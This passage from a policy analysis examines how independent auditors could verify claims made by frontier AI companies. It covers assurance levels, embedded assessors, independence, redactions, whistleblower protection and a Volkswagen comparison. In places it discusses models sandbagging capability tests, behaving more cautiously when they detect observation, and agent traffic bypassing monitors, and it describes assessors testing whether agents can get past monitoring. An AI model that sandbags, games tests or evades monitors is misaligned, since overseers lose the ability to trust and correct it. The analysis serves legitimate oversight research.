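Even with better engineering, the main limit on these methods would remain, which is that they cannot show whether a test is a good measure of safety. In the hacking audit, they could establish that a particular model refused 490 of 500 requests, but not that the requests resemble what real attackers would ask or that the model would behave the same way with tools attached. Cedar, the model from the sandbagging game, could have deliberately failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and the methods would have correctly proved that it gave each wrong answer. Cankaya's system has the same limit, because a model might get onto the approved list by passing a standard set of tests. Inspectors could then enforce the list perfectly and still let a dangerous model through.

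The methods are most useful when a calculation can settle the claim. For example, OpenAI could run Brown-Cohen and colleagues' depth calculator on the committed code of GPT-4 and Astra inside attested hardware and publish only the two numbers, without revealing either design. Outsiders would still have to allow for loose bounds, but they would have firmer evidence for the "factor of two" than interviews with staff could provide. Nobody has a program that can check the claim that Astra has no hidden objectives.

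## Arrangements that would make independent verification credible

When no calculation can settle a claim about a model, outsiders have to rely on an auditor's judgement. An audit that reports nothing bad is reassuring only to the extent that the public would have heard about a serious problem:

*P*(public hears of it) = *P*(auditor finds it) × *P*(auditor reports it plainly, if found) × *P*(company lets the report out, if written)

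Suppose these probabilities are 80%, 90% and 50% (the numbers are invented). The public would then hear about 36% of serious problems. If one company in five has such a problem and auditors raise no false alarms, the absence of a public report lowers the probability that a particular company has one from 20% to about 14%. It would lower it to about 7% if the company could not block reports, but only to 12% if the auditor had enough access to find every problem and the company could still block half the reports.

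Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluators' results useful now that leading companies have promised them access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he thinks that an auditor handed a million documents is no better off than one handed nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

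Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors should work to get evidence from their access. Auditors should write down their questions and criteria before seeing results, choose their own methods, and keep records detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the work. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### Four levels of assurance

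Readers also need to know how much checking a verdict is based on. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each adding to the access granted at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with chains of thought and token probabilities; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
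| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, interviews across departments | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud, and faults in anything not sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all training data, any decision or process | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
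| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every company within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

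An auditor who has only an architecture description does not reach even AAL-1, which requires queries. The levels measure confidence in the verdict, so an AAL-3 audit could establish that a company's safeguards are poor. They mainly rank how well an audit protects against deception by the company. A model that deceives its own developer is a separate problem, and Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques could go undetected in an AAL-3 audit.

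A verdict at any level can go out of date within days. They therefore want each certificate to name the model version and settings it covers, and to lapse or drop a level when something important changes.

### Seven choices about embedded assessors

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, works through the decisions that a company and its embedded assessors must make.

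| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as the company's own risk staff |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, continuously | Continuously |
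| When do they investigate? | When the company agrees, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment happened, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
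| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; a government body as a later step |

Combining sources of evidence helps because each can expose gaps in the others. In METR's first pilot at Anthropic, for example, an assessor found that changing one software setting made internal agents' traffic bypass monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so the company's documents probably would not have revealed it.

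Continuous assessment matters because companies often change their models and safeguards. If reviews happen every three months, a fault that appears at a random time goes unchecked for six weeks on average. Charnock and colleagues note that American nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors each and that bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. They accept periodic reviews as a stopgap where there are too few evaluators for continuous assessment.

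The quarterly reports would cover findings, evidence, limitations and any recommendations the company has not acted on. The company would reply with its own plan and its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Assessors could take a problem to the board if the senior employee plays it down, though this helps only if the board is independent and can force a change. Escalation to a government body would be a stronger safeguard, but Charnock and colleagues expect that companies might refuse to agree to it while assessments remain voluntary.

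### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. They want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they require that the money come from someone other than the company being audited. They also propose an official body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

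The main objection to strict independence rules is that the field is too small for them. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with six equally paying clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, so Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of a company whose shares they own, but let them assist if they disclose the holding.

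One solution is for the verifier not to charge the company. METR says it takes no funding from leading AI companies, but its independence is still in dispute. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out people at METR for ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

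METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

Someone close to a company might go easy on it, while someone already worried about AI might be too quick to see danger. Neither tie proves a finding wrong, and excluding everyone who has one would leave few people able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues also proposed a public register of interests, which would at least let readers learn of such ties from the auditor instead of from reporters.

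The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

### Who controls redactions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the company be allowed to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits, and want assessors to keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

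Chiodo told Krywko that a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if it starts by reserving a right to redact. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Chiodo's position seems too strict, because a report that explains how to evade a company's monitors could help an attacker. Edwards's objection is harder to answer. Almost any embarrassing detail about a company's methods is also commercially sensitive, so the ban on hiding bad news is difficult to enforce if the company applies it. An arbitrator could settle disagreements, and the board or a regulator could receive the full text, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases.

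Some companies might agree to an assessment only if they can block the whole report. Charnock and colleagues discuss such an exit clause, under which the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. Readers could draw their own conclusions from a missing report, but they could not tell whether the company blocked it because of a dangerous finding or a dispute over trade secrets.

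### A few insiders or many outsiders

Embedded assessors can follow up an unexpected finding in person with the engineer responsible, but they may also become friends with that engineer. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Charnock et al. suggest rotating assessors or having colleagues who work elsewhere review the assessors' findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new assessor has to learn the company's systems.

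More outside teams would be harder to capture and could check one another. If two teams each have a 60% chance of finding a fault and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But teams that share methods and receive the same records from the company will tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. Outside teams also can't see much of what embedded assessors see.

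Embedded assessors and outside teams work better together. The assessors could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and the outside teams could repeat the tests that don't need inside access. Staffing both would be difficult. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

### Trade secrets and security

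An auditor with deeper access to a model could leak more about it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that attackers, including states, could use a remote evaluation to steal or tamper with a model. They recommend combining technical, physical and legal protections, and having national authorities accredit evaluators. They preferred on-site evaluation, but in March 2025 they called it "currently unfeasible". METR carried out its first on-site evaluation a year later.

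Working on site reduces some of the risk, because the company doesn't have to send sensitive material over the internet. The company can also supply the laptops, log what assessors open and stop them from taking copies away. Patent lawsuits are a useful precedent for checking architecture claims. In these cases, one side's experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, and someone logs each inspection. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor who has to wait before joining a competitor could be less of a risk than an employee who can join one immediately.

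These protections don't answer every objection. Assessors overhear things outside their remit, and a court can demand their records. A US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that invites scrutiny may therefore create evidence for people who want to sue it, a risk that a company avoids by refusing. This is a good argument for requiring audits of every leading company.

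### Voluntary pledges and legal duties

So far the US government has preferred pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

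The accord at first had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one just by signing a contract.

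A White House official defended this approach to Curi, saying that the companies have the most expertise and can slow down if they think the danger is serious. Pledges are also quick to make and easy to revise, which is useful while auditing methods are immature. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, replied that what the companies are doing is good but depends on their goodwill.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers, from 2028, to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". This stops a company from declining an audit, but "retain" suggests that the company hires its own auditor. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, which is narrower than whether the models are safe, and an annual audit could miss several generations of models. The law would be more useful if it specified the auditor's access and independence as well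 as the audit's frequency.

### Protection for people who report problems

An auditor often depends on someone inside the company to say where to look. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for employees and, at AAL-4, rewards for people who reveal computing power the company has not accounted for. Charnock and colleagues want similar protection for assessors, so that they can take serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the company or their own employer. They also want the company to promise not to sue assessors for good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

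A case at OpenAI shows how hard it is to draw the line. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI says they violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

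Passing information to a safety organisation could be a responsible warning, a careless leak of secrets, or both, and neither account is enough to tell which this was. A company has to be able to dismiss staff who give away valuable secrets. But other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor about a real danger, whether or not this dismissal was justified.

The agreement with the assessors could state in advance what any employee may tell them without a manager's approval. The assessors would already be bound by confidentiality, so telling them something would not make it public. A board committee, or someone else outside management, could judge disputed disclosures before the company dismissed anyone.

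### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known failure of this kind of checking is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test, so on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

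When Volkswagen applied for approval of its cars, US rules required it to list any device that changed how the emission controls worked. It left out the defeat device. Officials who read the application had a description of the engine without the crucial part, and the laboratory test then appeared to confirm that the cars were clean.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company offered technical excuses for more than a year and confessed after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

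An AAL-1 audit could easily have missed Volkswagen's software, since the auditor largely accepts what the company says. An AAL-2 audit could have missed it too, because it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Verification worked in the Volkswagen case because outsiders measured the product in ordinary use without needing permission, and a regulator could stop sales. The White House accord does not provide for either safeguard.

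AI auditors would find it hard to copy the road test. The West Virginia researchers could drive the same cars that customers drove, whereas an AI company can change a model overnight and may never sell its riskiest one. The researchers could also measure nitrogen oxides with an instrument and compare the results with a legal limit, but no instrument measures hidden objectives. High emissions appeared on almost any drive, while a model might do something dangerous only once in a million conversations.

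Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, so somebody at the company knew about it and could have reported it. But a model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and interviewing staff would then reveal nothing. Krywko reports that Transluce found leading models tended to answer slightly more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An embedded assessor using a staff account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

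Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't help anticipate new problems. An auditor would therefore want both samples from ordinary use and tests designed to provoke rare behaviour.

### A minimum check for an architecture claim

Suppose a company says that its new model is at most twice as deep as an earlier one. A credible check could be fairly small:

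1. The company states the depth as a multiple of an open model's and publishes its counting method, as Sheffield and colleagues recommend.
2. An independent evaluator interviews several engineers separately, and staff have a safe way to report a false answer. Both ideas come from Redwood Research's proposal.
3. A specialist reads the model's code on a company computer and takes no copies, under the kind of security terms that Charnock and colleagues describe. The specialist can also run Brown-Cohen and colleagues' depth calculator and look for paths that the calculator or the engineers might miss, such as a shared cache.
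4. The evaluator compares statistical signatures of the examined and deployed models, a method that Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-2.
5. The evaluator publishes the figure, says whether any redaction affects it, and names the version it covers. Charnock and colleagues supply the rule on redactions and Brundage and colleagues the expiry condition.

### A fuller check for a safety claim

If the company claims that its safeguards would probably stop an internal agent from attacking another company, the auditor has to examine the model, the safeguards and the people who respond to alarms.

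| Element | What it would involve | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty | The company cannot decline the audit | Illinois SB 315, for annual audits |
| Independent payment | The money comes from someone other than the company | Brundage and colleagues, for AAL-3 |
| Qualified auditors | A national authority accredits them | Tlaie and Farrell |
| Full access | Agents, weights, checkpoints, training records, logs and staff, on the same terms as internal risk teams | Charnock and colleagues |
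| Live tests | Assessors try to get an agent past the real monitors and permissions | Charnock and colleagues |
| Samples of ordinary use | Assessors choose records of agents' everyday work, so the evidence doesn't come only from tests | Chiodo, in Krywko |
| A second opinion | A separately selected team repeats the most important work | Brundage and colleagues, for AAL-4 |
| Regular publication | Detailed quarterly reports with narrow redactions | Charnock and colleagues |
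| Someone who can act | Unresolved dangers go to the board and then to a government body | Charnock and colleagues |
| Safe reporting | Staff and assessors can raise concerns without retaliation | Brundage and colleagues; Charnock and colleagues |

A second team adds little if the company picks both teams, and quarterly reports add little if the company can remove their conclusions. A company could start on the access, live tests and reports now. But it can't make its auditor independent on its own, and both the White House accord and the Illinois law appear to leave companies to hire their own auditors.
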